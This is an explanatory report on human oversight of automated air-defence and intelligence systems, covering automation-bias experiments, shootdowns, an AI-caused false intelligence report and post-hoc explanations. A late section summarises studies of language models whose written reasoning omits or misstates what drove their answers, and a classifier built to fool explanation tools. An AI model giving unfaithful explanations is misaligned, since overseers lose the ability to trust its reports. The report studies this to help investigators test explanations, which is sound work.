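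Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as overconfidence among beginners. But the figures count every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so they measure how much the advice influenced people, not how often it misled them. The fall at the upper end is also based on few people, since only 25 respondents answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

Horowitz and Kahn argued that the public could stand in for military personnel because there was no reason to expect the two groups to identify aircraft differently. Their later study with Samotin found a clear difference, which is a good reason to be careful about applying the results of experiments on civilians to trained crews.

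People deferred to the machine far more often in the two simulated drone missions described in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). The first had 135 participants in a laboratory, and the second had 423 online. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight pictures for 0.65 seconds each, marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile.

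When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answer 58.3 per cent of the time in the laboratory and 67.3 per cent online. Their first answers had been right in 72.1 and 65.0 per cent of rounds, but accuracy dropped to 53.8 and 41.3 per cent after the robot disagreed. Online accuracy could fall below 50 per cent because participants were usually right at first, so the robot's random objections were usually wrong.

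The robot also affected people who kept their answers. Their confidence rose by about 16 percentage points when it agreed with them, although its agreement contained no information. An officer at a real console whose first impression matches the machine's label may likewise feel that two sources have confirmed that impression, when both rest on the same data.

Holbrook and colleagues call this a strong tendency to overtrust unreliable AI, but participants had some reason to defer to the robot. They were unsure of their own memories, and the online group rated the robot as more capable than themselves. Nobody told participants which answers were right, so they had no direct way to discover that the robot's advice was random. Changing their answers would have been sensible if the robot had been as good as they believed.

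The two sets of results may differ partly because the young civilians in the aircraft task had a picture to check, while Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory. If the civilians did as well in the timed rounds as in practice, they gave in about a third of the time when wrong advice contradicted them. The comparison is loose because the tasks and the people also differed.

People may not notice how much a machine influences them. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military ethical decisions, participants often wrote that they did not trust a computer's morals, and none described following the AI blindly. These are people's own accounts of moral decisions, whereas Holbrook and colleagues recorded what people did when unsure of a fact.

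### How close the tasks come to an air defence post

| | Aircraft task (Kahn and colleagues, Horowitz and Kahn) | Drone task (Holbrook and colleagues) | Air defence post |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people judge | A partly hidden picture of an aircraft | Which symbol a picture carried | Moving tracks, often many at once |
| Time | 7 or 10 seconds to identify | No limit on deciding | Seconds to minutes |
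| When the machine's answer arrives | After the person's own | After the person's own | Often before the person has formed a view |
| How often the machine is wrong | About half the time | No better than chance | Usually much less often |
| Means of checking | The picture and a guide | Memory | Raw track data, radio, other units |

The aircraft task is closer to military threat classification because it sets a short deadline and asks people to tell friend from enemy, but neither task requires them to judge a pilot's intent. Holbrook and colleagues say they meant their task only to make the decision feel serious, not to resemble real military threat detection.

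Both tasks probably make supervision easier in one respect, because everyone had to commit to an answer before seeing the machine's and so had an independent opinion to defend. An operator who first sees a track when it is already labeled "hostile" has not had the chance to form one.

The machines in these experiments were also wrong unusually often. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A crew whose system has been right for months may therefore be less likely to notice its first serious mistake than a volunteer is to notice an error by a machine that is wrong half the time.

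The aircraft task could not measure errors of omission, in which people do nothing because the machine raises no alert, as when a crew never looks at an unlabelled object. Training and real danger might improve or worsen a crew's performance, so the cadets' 8.3 per cent is not an estimate of how often an air defence officer would approve a wrong label.

### Rejecting a machine that is right

Supervisors can also do harm by rejecting a machine's advice despite good reason to follow it, a tendency researchers call algorithm aversion. John Babick, writing about destroyers in CIMSEC's *Future Tech*, asks whether sailors will trust AI enough to use it while still thinking for themselves.

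Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds and civilians in 45.1 per cent, and conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias. These figures are probably much too high, because the study counts advice as followed only if the person switched to it. The advice was right in about half of the rounds, so 44.4 per cent of all rounds would mean that cadets rejected nearly nine-tenths of the correct advice. But they were good at the task, so correct advice would usually have matched their first answer, and most of the counted rejections were probably agreements.

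Kahn and colleagues also cite Vincennes as a case of algorithm aversion because, they argue, Aegis correctly identified the airliner and the crew rejected its output. But the track was labeled "unknown assumed enemy", so the crew misread or ignored correct data rather than overruling a system that had identified the aircraft as civilian.

Whether a supervisor helps depends heavily on what share of the "hostile" labels are false. Suppose a supervisor spots half of all false labels but wrongly overrules 5 per cent of the correct ones. On a day with 40 false labels and one correct one, the supervisor spares 20 friendly aircraft on average and has a one-in-20 chance of letting the attacker through. In a raid with 40 correct labels and one false one, the same supervisor lets two missiles through on average and has an even chance of sparing the one friendly aircraft.

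Time is also part of the argument that automation is the only workable defence against saturation attacks, in which an enemy fires more weapons at once than the defenders can handle one by one. A captain might have 35 seconds to decide whether to fire at a single fast missile. If eight arrive together and an officer needs ten seconds to check each, the officer can check only three in that time. The crew must then either fire at the other five without checking them individually or hold fire.

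The argument is strong for fast missiles arriving together, but weaker for other kinds of raid. A drone flying at 100 knots takes six minutes to cover ten nautical miles, and in that time one officer working at the same pace could check more than 30 drones. The possibility of a raid also doesn't justify leaving a system in automatic mode whenever one might come, and no saturation attack was under way when the Patriot battery shot down the Tornado.

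### Whether air defence has made weak control normal

The political scientists Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts argue in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021) that air defence has already set a low standard for human control, with little public debate. They surveyed 28 air defence systems and studied accidents including the loss of flight 655 and the Patriot shootdowns. In their account, designers automated one function after another over several decades, and operators went from doing the work to watching a machine do it. Operators remained formally responsible for the shot but often lacked the knowledge, information or time to question it.

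After years of using these systems, armed forces came to treat this form of human supervision as normal. Bode and Watts worry that it has become an unspoken benchmark for newer autonomous weapons. A government can point to a person at a console as proof of human control without showing that this person could have recognised a mistake. Bode and Watts conclude that operators need to understand how a system selects targets and where it tends to fail, know enough about the surrounding situation, and be able to question the machine's choice.

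The Patriot cases fit this argument well, because the Army knew of the software's fault and did not teach crews about it. The Gettysburg shootdown and the losses of flights 655 and 752 fit it less well, because people made the final identification in all three. These accidents support the claim that operators were in a poor position to judge, but do not show that giving people more of the work would have prevented the shootdowns.

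Defenders of automation can also reply that people exercise control mainly before an engagement. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) develop this idea for military robots in general. They argue that "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate over autonomous weapons, assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them. They propose that the person act as a commander who states the purpose, sets limits and an acceptable level of risk, and leaves execution to others. A ship's captain would then decide which kinds of target the system may engage by itself, in which direction and for how long, but would not review each shot.

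This moves the judgement to a time when people can think, and offers a way to survive the raid of eight missiles. But commanders can delegate to human subordinates partly because a good subordinate notices when an order no longer suits the situation. Hepworth and colleagues themselves rate several principles of this style of command as only partly applicable to machines. If a friendly jet with broken IFF enters the sector, an automatic mode will still apply the captain's limits to it. Someone must keep checking that the limits make sense and be able to suspend the mode quickly.

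The reply is therefore most persuasive for missiles over open sea, where few friendly objects look similar. Near an airfield, the limits a captain set an hour earlier may already be out of date. Bode and Watts's objection still applies there, since the person who could correct the limits may not know enough to do so.

### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East because a false intelligence report claimed it was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the case for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

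*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises a CNN account that relies on four unnamed people. In that account, an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.

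Commanders treated the report as accurate, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board the ship when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation. The Indian Express's *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports that more experienced analysts found the mistake.

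The reviewers had what a supervisor needs. They could check the chatbot's reading against the original intelligence, which they knew how to interpret, and someone had the authority to call off the boarding. They also had time. A cargo ship at 15 knots takes four hours to cover 60 nautical miles, while a jet at 420 knots takes under nine minutes.

Even so, the check came very late. The standard format probably made the report look like ordinary analysis, and having more commanders read it could not add evidence for its one claim. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* notes that there is no public information on which checks the report passed before it reached the boarding force. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. One source told CNN that the episode "almost started a war", but that is a guess about how China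 would have responded to a boarding that never happened.

Other details suggest that the analyst's mistake was not isolated. CNN's sources described similar AI errors elsewhere in the intelligence agencies and pressure on analysts to work faster. Several thought that younger analysts were more likely to trust AI without enough checking, according to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*. The cadets had good results, but comparing a wing with a diagram is a much easier check than reading a manifest. Defense One (2026) reports that researchers at the Wharton business school found chatbot users spending less and less time checking answers, and sometimes relying on answers they knew were wrong.

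The case is good evidence that people who have hours to check and access to the original data can catch a machine's error, but also that they may not check until an operation is under way. It can't be used to estimate how often reviewers catch errors, because nobody outside the military knows how many false reports they have missed. It also provides little direct evidence about an air defence crew, because a chatbot reading a manifest can fail in ways that a track classifier does not, and because a crew can watch an aircraft move, query it and call another ship.

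A crew with 35 seconds would probably do worse than the reviewers if it could check a label only by tracing the data behind it, since experienced analysts had to look more closely at the source material to do that. The crew could do better if a separate source, such as a carrier controller's list of returning jets, were already on the screen when the label appeared.

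## Explanations given after the shot

After a weapon is fired, outsiders learn about the decision mostly through explanations from the crew, their superiors or the software, which can be sincere and still wrong. In September 2025, soldiers at a Danish camp fired 43 shots into the evening sky at what they took for a drone. Until October 2026, the armed forces gave a time for the shots that was at least 12 minutes too late, when a passing airliner had already gone.

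### Memory, defence, law and software

When crew members recall what happened, they reconstruct it and fill gaps with things they learned later or heard from colleagues, usually without noticing. One of the Vincennes crew remembered flight 655 at 7,800 feet around the time of the launch, but investigators traced that figure to the aircraft's fall after the missile hit.

An official defence is what a government or armed force tells the public. Officials often speak within hours, when they know little beyond the crew's first reports, so they can repeat the crew's errors in good faith. Later they have a reason to stay consistent with their first statement.

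Lawyers writing a legal justification look for facts that show the rules allowed the shot. Some of those facts may be true without having influenced the decision to fire. If a captain fired because of a misread altitude, a lawyer can still point to unanswered radio warnings.

Software can also produce explanations, as a chart of the inputs that mattered most or as a written reason. Either may inaccurately describe the calculation that produced the label.

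All four can turn into post-hoc justification, where the reasons given after a decision either did not produce it or are not supported by the record. The term covers both lies and honest mistakes about one's own reasons.

### Five accounts and how long they lasted

The times below run from the incident to the first official correction.

| Incident | Official account before correction | Later evidence | Time until correction |
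|---|---|---|---|
| Flight 655, 3 July 1988 | A fast aircraft, descending outside its air corridor | A slower one, climbing inside the corridor | 47 days |
| Flight 752, 8 January 2020 | A technical fault | Two Iranian missiles | 3 days |
| Kabul strike, 29 August 2021 | A car full of explosives | An aid worker's car; ten civilians dead | 19 days |
| Borris, 28 September 2025 | Shots at about 20:20, after an airliner had left | Shots between 20:06 and 20:08, as it passed | 368 days |
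| El Paso, February 2026 | A drone flown by a Mexican cartel | Unnamed officials describe a party balloon | Unsettled; a congressman was still seeking a report in June 2026 |

A quick correction can be incomplete. Iran admitted after three days that its forces had shot down flight 752, but its investigators took another 14 months to publish their final explanation, and Canada still disputes much of it. It is also unclear which officials knew about the missiles when they denied the shootdown.

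In the first four cases, evidence independent of the crew's memory did much to force the correction. The Vincennes had data tapes, and foreign governments had intelligence on the missiles over Tehran. In Kabul, reporters traced the driver's employer and colleagues. At Borris, residents had sent each other timestamped messages.

### From the ship's message to the Pentagon podium

Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, briefed reporters on the day flight 655 was shot down. According to the Los Angeles Times (1988), he said the local commanders had fired in self-defence and that the airliner had been outside its corridor. The newspaper's *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* adds that he said the aircraft was diving at more than 500 miles an hour, at a height of 7,000 to 9,000 feet.

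These figures closely match what the crew believed. They remembered 445 or 450 knots (512 or 518 miles an hour), and the ship reported that day that the aircraft was at 7,800 feet and descending. Crowe was probably passing on the crew's mistake. He also said his judgement rested on the information then available, and promised a full investigation.

Other officials were less careful. On 11 July President Reagan's spokesman said that the president still considered the ship's conduct "justifiable defensive actions" (Fitzwater, 1988, *Statement by Assistant to the President for Press Relations Fitzwater*). Rear Admiral Fogarty's investigation report is dated 28 July, 17 days later. In August, according to Time, the State Department's legal adviser reminded a congressional committee of Reagan's endorsement, although leaks from the investigation were by then contradicting the claims it was based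 on.

The leaks differed on some details. Time's sources said the airliner was flying at about 400 miles an hour at 12,000 feet, while the Los Angeles Times comparison gives 400 to 475 miles an hour and 10,000 feet. Both accounts describe it as climbing, and the figures may be from different moments. The Pentagon had also said that the airliner was sending a military identification signal. Officials told ABC News that this signal came from a distant plane, according to Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988). Time's sources attributed it to a C-130 transport at Bandar Abbas, but the magazine noted that a C-130's signal differs from an F-14's.

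Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci approved the report on 19 August, a day after Crowe endorsed it, according to the U.S. Department of Defense copy. At the press conference that day, he and Crowe conceded that the crew had made mistakes. But Carlucci said the errors "were not crucial to the fateful decision" individually and did not decisively change the picture together. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew* reports that he also overrode the investigators, who had wanted a letter of censure for one officer.

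The Pentagon kept its conclusion after correcting its facts, which is suspicious but not necessarily wrong. In the briefing quoted by The MacNeil/Lehrer NewsHour, Crowe had called it "more important" that the aircraft was heading directly for the ship, and that part was true. Carlucci claimed that a crew with correct data would still have fired, but Fogarty thought Rogers might not have.

### Borris, 28 September 2025

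Unknown drones had reportedly closed Copenhagen's airport six days before the shots at Borris, a camp and firing range in western Denmark where soldiers were guarding Ukrainian trainees. Denmark's Defence Command (Forsvarskommandoen) described the evening in *Resume af evaluering af Forsvarets indsats ifm. luftobservationer*, published in June 2026.

In this version, someone saw a flying object at about 20:05, checked a flight-tracking website and found an airliner at 2,800 metres. Ten minutes later, people in several parts of the camp saw another object, at 150 to 200 metres. They watched it for about five minutes under a clear sky, and at about 20:20 experienced marksmen fired at it on the duty officer's orders. No relevant flight was near Borris at 20:20, so the Defence Command thought it unlikely that the soldiers had shot at a crewed aircraft.

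A message a resident sent at 20:09 undermined the timeline. He told an acquaintance that soldiers had just shot at a plane over the camp. *Bombe i dronesag* (Martinsen, 2026) summarises the discovery by the broadcaster TV 2 and says the man remembered a hum like an aircraft's, then many shots. *'They just shot at a plane'* (sUAS News, 2026) adds that flight data showed a Widerøe turboprop directly over the camp between 20:06 and 20:07. The defence minister asked for a review.

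On 1 October 2026 the army revised the time of the shots to between 20:06 and 20:08. B.T.'s *Forsvaret erkender forkert tidslinje i sag om skud ved passagerfly* (2026) explains that the new time comes from a video taken at 20:06 and a phone company's record of a call at 20:07:57, which investigators think someone made after the shooting. The army chief, Peter Boysen, took responsibility for the error. But the soldiers insisted they had "under no circumstances" fired at a plane, according to B.T.'s *Forsvaret erkender fejl men afviser skud mod fly* (2026), and the army still thinks they probably fired at one or more drones. The official statement, quoted in Swissinfo's *Las Fuerzas Armadas danesas admiten fallos en un informe sobre incursiones*, says only that an overlap with the airliner cannot be ruled out.

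The new time removes the main argument against a mistake, that the airliner had left. The army has two other arguments. One is that the bullets could reach only about 1,900 metres, while the airliner never came within about 2,700 metres of the marksmen. B.T. gives its height as 2,100 metres rather than 2,800, but it would have been out of reach either way. The marksmen therefore could not have hit the airliner, but they may still have aimed at it, because soldiers who thought the object was 150 metres up would have believed it was in range.

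The soldiers also say they fired in a completely different direction. Confirmation of this would settle the matter, but the only evidence is their memory. Their estimates of size are harder to use, because a turboprop with a 28-metre wingspan seen from 2,700 metres looks as wide as a two-metre drone at roughly 190 metres. Witnesses also said that the object filled most or all of a rifle sight. If the sight showed a field six degrees wide, an object that filled it at 175 metres would be about 18 metres across, far too big for an ordinary drone, while the turboprop would have filled only a tenth of the sight's width. At least one of these recollections is probably wrong.

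Oddly, the army had already settled on 20:06 to 20:08 before it gave 20:20 in an account of November 2025. The revised account doesn't explain the change, which could have been a cover-up or an honest error. A staff officer who was sure that the target had been a drone might have distrusted a time that put an airliner overhead and looked for a later one. The public evidence doesn't establish whether there was a drone, an airliner mistaken for one, or both.

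### El Paso, February 2026

On the night of 10 February 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered a ten-day closure of the airspace over El Paso, Texas, but lifted it about eight hours later. In a post quoted by ASIS International, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy wrote that the authorities had "acted swiftly to address a cartel drone incursion". An administration official told reporters that the military had disabled several cartel drones but gave no evidence, according to ABC News' *FAA shutdown of El Paso airspace triggered by dispute over Pentagon laser* (2026).

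Within a day, an unnamed official gave a different account, saying that Customs and Border Protection had used a military laser that week to shoot down what it believed was a cartel drone, and that the object now appeared to have been a mylar party balloon (NPR, *El Paso airspace closure due to use of U.S. military anti-drone technology*, 2026). Kim, Finley and colleagues (2026), reporting for the Associated Press, traced the closure to Pentagon plans to test the laser. A later Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, *U.S. military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say*, says that the laser hit nothing. ABC News could not establish whether the balloon or a second incident had prompted the closure. AVweb's *Conflicting Accounts Emerge Following El Paso Airspace Shutdown* notes that Mexican officials knew of no drone activity at the border.

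Duffy's statement may have been true. Officials had told Congress that sensors detected more than 27,000 drones within about 500 metres of the border in the second half of 2024, or nearly 150 a day. A cartel drone probably did cross near El Paso that week. But if drones cross almost every day, one more does not explain why the FAA closed the airspace on that particular night, while a dispute over an uncoordinated laser does.

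The matter was still open four months later. *US Rep. Gabe Vasquez seeks report on what caused El Paso airport* (Lopez, 2026) describes a congressman's attempt to make the Pentagon report on how the agencies had coordinated. In September, CBS News' *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75% after U.S. uses laser weapon* described the February episode as part of months of training and reported that the military first brought down suspicious drones with the laser on 25 and 26 August. Those dates are consistent with the laser having hit a balloon or missed its target in February. They do not quite rule out a drone, because the border agency, not the military, fired the laser in February.

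### The honest and reasonable mistake

Whether the law excuses a mistaken shot often depends on whether the person who fired honestly and reasonably believed that an attack was coming. The belief is honest if the person really held it, and reasonable if a sensible commander with the same information in the same circumstances could have held it too. A captain who sincerely mistakes an airliner for a fighter after ignoring the altitude on the nearest screen has an honest belief, but it may not be a reasonable one.

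Lawyers disagree about whether this also excuses the state. Article 51 of the United Nations Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". On a strict reading, a state that fires when there is no attack has broken the law, even if the error was understandable. The International Court of Justice leaned towards this reading in 2003, when it called the requirement of necessity "strict and objective" in a case about American attacks on Iranian oil platforms.

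On the other reading, an honest and reasonable mistake is not a violation. The United States suggested this after it shot down flight 655, and several other governments, including Britain, France, Germany and Japan, seemed to agree. The international lawyer Marko Milanovic tentatively supports a narrow version that covers only on-the-spot defensive reactions with no time to deliberate. Iran took the case to the International Court, but the two countries settled in 1996 before the judges ruled.

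Once a war is under way, separate rules govern the choice of targets. There is broader agreement that these rules allow for honest and reasonable mistakes if the attacker took feasible precautions. Some scholars would still hold states responsible for serious harm caused by autonomous weapons regardless of fault, but states have not accepted this.

The strict reading is harsh on a state whose crew did everything right, but it does not require punishing the crew. It mainly determines who bears the loss, and a dead passenger's family did nothing to cause that loss. The stronger objection is that a state can hardly defend itself if it must be certain before it fires. A state can also pay compensation without admitting a violation, as the United States offered to do in 1988.

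### What was known, and by whom

Crowe made the usual reply to critics of a mistaken shot, which is that they know things the crew did not. In the Los Angeles Times article *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, he says Rogers "could hardly" both protect his ship and clear up every ambiguity in the time he had. The investigators estimated that Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after he first saw the aircraft as a possible threat.

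This is the right rule for judging a captain. The fact that the aircraft turned out to be an airliner does not by itself show that the decision was unreasonable, just as a lucky guess would not show that it was reasonable. But the rule covers only the decision, and does not excuse officials who give a wrong account weeks later, when they have the tapes and plenty of time.

"Known at the time" is also ambiguous. The Vincennes's consoles showed the airliner climbing, but Rogers was not looking at them. The US Army knew from tests that Patriot's software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the crew that shot down the Tornado did not. That crew's belief may have been reasonable even if the Army's decision to leave them uninformed was not. Legal reviewers who consider only what the person at the console believed will miss mistakes an organisation made months earlier.

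An officer who accepts software's "hostile" label is relying on tests, training and settings that other people were responsible for. A government that calls the officer's belief reasonable should therefore be able to show why it was reasonable to trust the software in that place and with that kind of traffic. This matters more as software does more of the identifying.

### When the label becomes the reason

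Crowe said Rogers was prudent to assume that the contact was connected with the gunboat battle "until proven otherwise", and that the proof never came. He and Carlucci argued that even without the supposed military signal, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified, assumed hostile", and the crew would have treated it as a potential threat.

That account probably explains why the crew were suspicious, but it is circular as a defence of their suspicion. Standing orders gave this kind of label to every track that originated in Iran, so a scheduled airliner was as certain to receive it as a fighter. The label therefore had a likelihood ratio of 1, and Rogers could have learned nothing from it about this aircraft except where it came from.

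A computed label can mislead in the same way. Suppose one aircraft in 1,000 is an attacker, and the software labels an aircraft "hostile" because of a missing IFF reply, which has a likelihood ratio of 20. The chance that the aircraft is an attacker is then about 2 per cent. If a report lists the missing reply and the label as separate reasons, a reader may apply the ratio twice and put the chance at 29 per cent, even though the label adds no evidence beyond the missing reply.

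A label is evidence for someone who cannot see the data behind it. If tests show that the software labels 99 per cent of attackers and 1 per cent of harmless aircraft "hostile", a captain who sees only that label can give it a likelihood ratio of 99. Investigators can examine the data afterwards, so they should cite the missing reply rather than the label.

Words in a report can have the same effect as a label on a screen. The Danish forces received nearly 200 reports of objects over military sites between 22 September and 6 October 2025. Until 29 September, the day after the shots at Borris, they headed such reports "drone incident" even when nobody had confirmed a drone. Some of the objects probably were drones, but the Defence Command admits that the reports varied in quality and very probably did not all concern drones, that one object could have been a glider, and that it had no clear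 picture of normal drone activity. Reports also increased as the Command posted more lookouts. Anyone who counted the headings would have seen what looked like strong evidence of a drone campaign, and so would have had a reason to take the next light in the sky for a drone.

According to lawmakers, the military used a laser to destroy a Customs and Border Protection drone in Texas two weeks after the El Paso closure. *Pentagon shoots down US Customs and Border Protection drone with laser system* (Muntean, Skores and Dautrich, 2026) quotes a joint statement in which the agencies called the drone "seemingly threatening". This may accurately describe the operators' impression, but it omits what the drone did to give that impression, which an outsider would need to know to judge whether the shot was reasonable.

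After the Kabul strike, the military cited the attack's outcome to justify it. Central Command said large secondary explosions showed that the car had held a substantial amount of explosives. People who already believed the car carried a bomb naturally took a second blast as confirmation. Officials later thought a propane tank was the more likely cause.

### How software produces its reasons

A feature-importance display ranks the inputs by how much they contributed to a score. The simplest method replaces one input with a typical value, runs the classifier again and records how far the score moves. Another method, based on Shapley values from game theory, starts with typical values for all inputs, restores the real values one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the score.

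The two methods can disagree about the same aircraft. Suppose a classifier gives 10 points to a track with no warning signs, and 90 to a track with a missing IFF reply, an unanswered radio warning, or both. If an aircraft has both, replacing either sign alone with a normal reading leaves the score at 90, so the first method gives each an importance of zero. The Shapley method gives each 40. Both calculations are correct, but an officer who sees only the chart could draw opposite conclusions depending on which method produced it.

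The choice of "typical" also matters, since a descent looks unusual beside cruising airliners and ordinary beside landing ones. Designers can build classifiers that make these displays misleading. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) describes one that decided cases by race while LIME and SHAP, two popular explanation methods, attributed its decisions to harmless inputs. This worked because both methods test a classifier on artificial cases, which this one could recognise and treat differently.

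Written reasons come from a language model, which generates text piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of the text before it. If the model has already answered "hostile" and someone asks why, that answer is part of the text it continues, so it will tend to write reasons that fit "hostile", whatever produced the label. Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. That reasoning can affect the answer, but it may omit other factors that did too.

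In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether AI models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had almost certainly caused the change, so the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Claude's reasoning was longer on average when it left out the hint, so the detail in an explanation was not evidence of its honesty.

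*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested models without hints, asking whether one thing was larger or later than another and then asking again with the two things swapped. Some models answered yes to both questions and wrote a plausible argument each time. This happened in 13 per cent of question pairs for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length first. The method detects only explanations that contradict each other, so the low figure does not conflict with the Anthropic result for the same model.

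A correct answer can also come with a false explanation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced the internal steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

These models are all old by late-2026 standards, and none of the experiments involved radar tracks, so the percentages do not apply to a current military system. The experiments do show that a fluent and relevant explanation can leave out the actual cause. A review board that reads "the aircraft was descending towards the ship" in a log can't assume that the descent affected the label.

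### Changing the cited cue

Investigators can check an explanation given after the shot by changing only the cue it cites in the recorded inputs, rerunning the classifier, and seeing whether the classification changes.

Under the scoring formula used earlier for three aircraft, the returning fighter whose IFF reply fails to reach the display scores 92 points. Suppose that the software labels anything above 60 as hostile and attributes the fighter's label to its descent.

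| Change to the recorded input | Threat score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | Hostile |
| Level flight instead of a descent | 77 | Hostile |
| Radio warning answered | 62 | Hostile |
| Valid military IFF reply received | 22 | Not hostile |

The descent raised the score, but only the missing IFF reply was enough by itself to decide the label. An investigator who knew this would examine the IFF equipment.

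A tester sometimes has to change more than one thing at a time. In the classifier that gives 90 points for either of two signs, removing one sign doesn't change the label, so the tester has to remove both to see that they mattered. The altered track must also be physically possible. If the tester sets the descent rate to zero while the recorded altitudes keep falling, the classifier receives data unlike any it has processed before, and its answer means little. A language model's output can vary from run to run, so the tester should repeat each version many times.

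Nobody can rerun a captain's decision in this way. When Carlucci claimed that the errors aboard the Vincennes did not matter, he was imagining the decision without them. Testing fresh crews in a simulator, some with the correct altitude and some with the false descent, would have given a better answer.

The test also requires someone to have saved the exact inputs and the same version of the software. It shows only whether a cue caused the label. If a classifier labeled the Tornado a missile because of its missing IFF reply, an explanation citing that cue would pass even though the label was wrong.

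## Changes to displays, software and firing procedures

If a missing IFF reply led to a wrong "hostile" label, an investigator can recommend fixing the equipment, making the display show when it has failed, allowing the software to label a contact "unknown", or forbidding crews to fire until a second source confirms the label. The US Navy spent more than $55 million on corrections to its Aegis combat system after the cruiser Gettysburg shot down an American jet. There is little evidence about which changes help trained crews. Some of the best comes from a simulator trial reported in 1996, in which eight experienced teams identified more of the important contacts early when they had an extra display.

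### Showing when equipment has failed

Gettysburg's watch team treated returning jets as unknown partly because of an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) quotes that phrase from the investigation.

During normal operations, software can check how reliably IFF is working. The crew usually knows from another source, such as the carrier's controllers, that certain aircraft are friendly. Suppose the ship queries ten of them and three do not reply. If working equipment loses one reply in 100, the chance of losing three or more out of ten is about 1 in 9,000, so the equipment is almost certainly faulty. The display can then mark every track that has not replied "IFF unreliable", and the software can give a missing reply less weight in the threat score.

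Each unit on a data link can send a short test message every few seconds, and the display can show how long ago the last one arrived. Software can check sensor alignment by comparing an airliner's bearing on radar with the position the airliner broadcasts. A single comparison would have exposed an error as large as the 105-degree misalignment that Iran reported for the launcher that shot down flight 752, but detecting a one-degree error would require averaging comparisons over many aircraft.

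These checks use none of the crew's decision time, but crews learn to ignore a warning that is always on. Gettysburg's Mode 5 failed eleven times a day on average, so a general alarm would have sounded about every two hours. A mark beside the affected track is more useful, because an officer sees it while judging that track. The marks also make some attackers harder to recognise, because a missing IFF reply becomes weaker evidence that a track is hostile. The crew then has to find better evidence, which may take longer than they have before a missile hits.

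### The repairs after Gettysburg

A senior officer gave the $55 million figure at the Navy's press briefing, according to The War Zone. It covers Aegis faults in general, not just the IFF problem. More than 30 surface warships had taken part in sustained combat, and the Navy had identified several software faults that put their crews at risk. The Navy also began 15 training initiatives under its development centre for surface warfare. The War Zone gives no breakdown of the money or the initiatives.

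A new Office of Warfighting Advantage is responsible for adding lessons from accidents to later training, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). This responds to the investigators' finding that the crew relied too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's technology. But even well-trained crews need to be warned about specific faults when they occur. The Navy also had 18,000 unfilled positions at sea, which makes it harder to release people for training.

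Outsiders can't tell how well the repairs have worked. According to Marine Corps Times, the Navy blacked out many of the investigation's conclusions. *Aegis Modernization Program*, a fiscal year 2025 report by the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E), describes continuing problems with hardware reliability and software stability in the Aegis display and the SPY-1 radar. In March 2025, three months after the shootdown, a test aboard USS Chosin, a cruiser of Gettysburg's class, found performance problems in both Aegis and the CEC network. Some of the corrections may have come after that test, but the same report rates a newer Aegis version unsuitable for operations because of low reliability and availability.

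*War on Iran gives U.S. Navy real-time view of combat system performance* (Taylor, 2026) reports a Navy admiral's statement that engineers can now watch combat systems during operations and send improvements to deployed ships sooner than ever. Lockheed Martin has delivered an Aegis version with a reworked display component and plans updates every six months, according to Military Embedded Systems. Faster updates shorten the time crews must work with a known fault, but they also require crews to learn a changed system twice a year, and a hurried correction can introduce a new fault.

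### Software that can answer "unknown"

The British board of inquiry into the Tornado's loss wanted Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles narrowed from all such missiles worldwide to those Iraq was known to have. Narrower criteria prevent false alarms when a friendly jet flies like a missile the enemy does not own, but the system will not recognize such a missile if the enemy has secretly bought one. Designers could reduce that risk by using the wide list for alerts and the narrow list for recommendations to fire. A track that fitted only the wide list would appear as "resembles a missile not known in this area", and an officer would have to look for other evidence.

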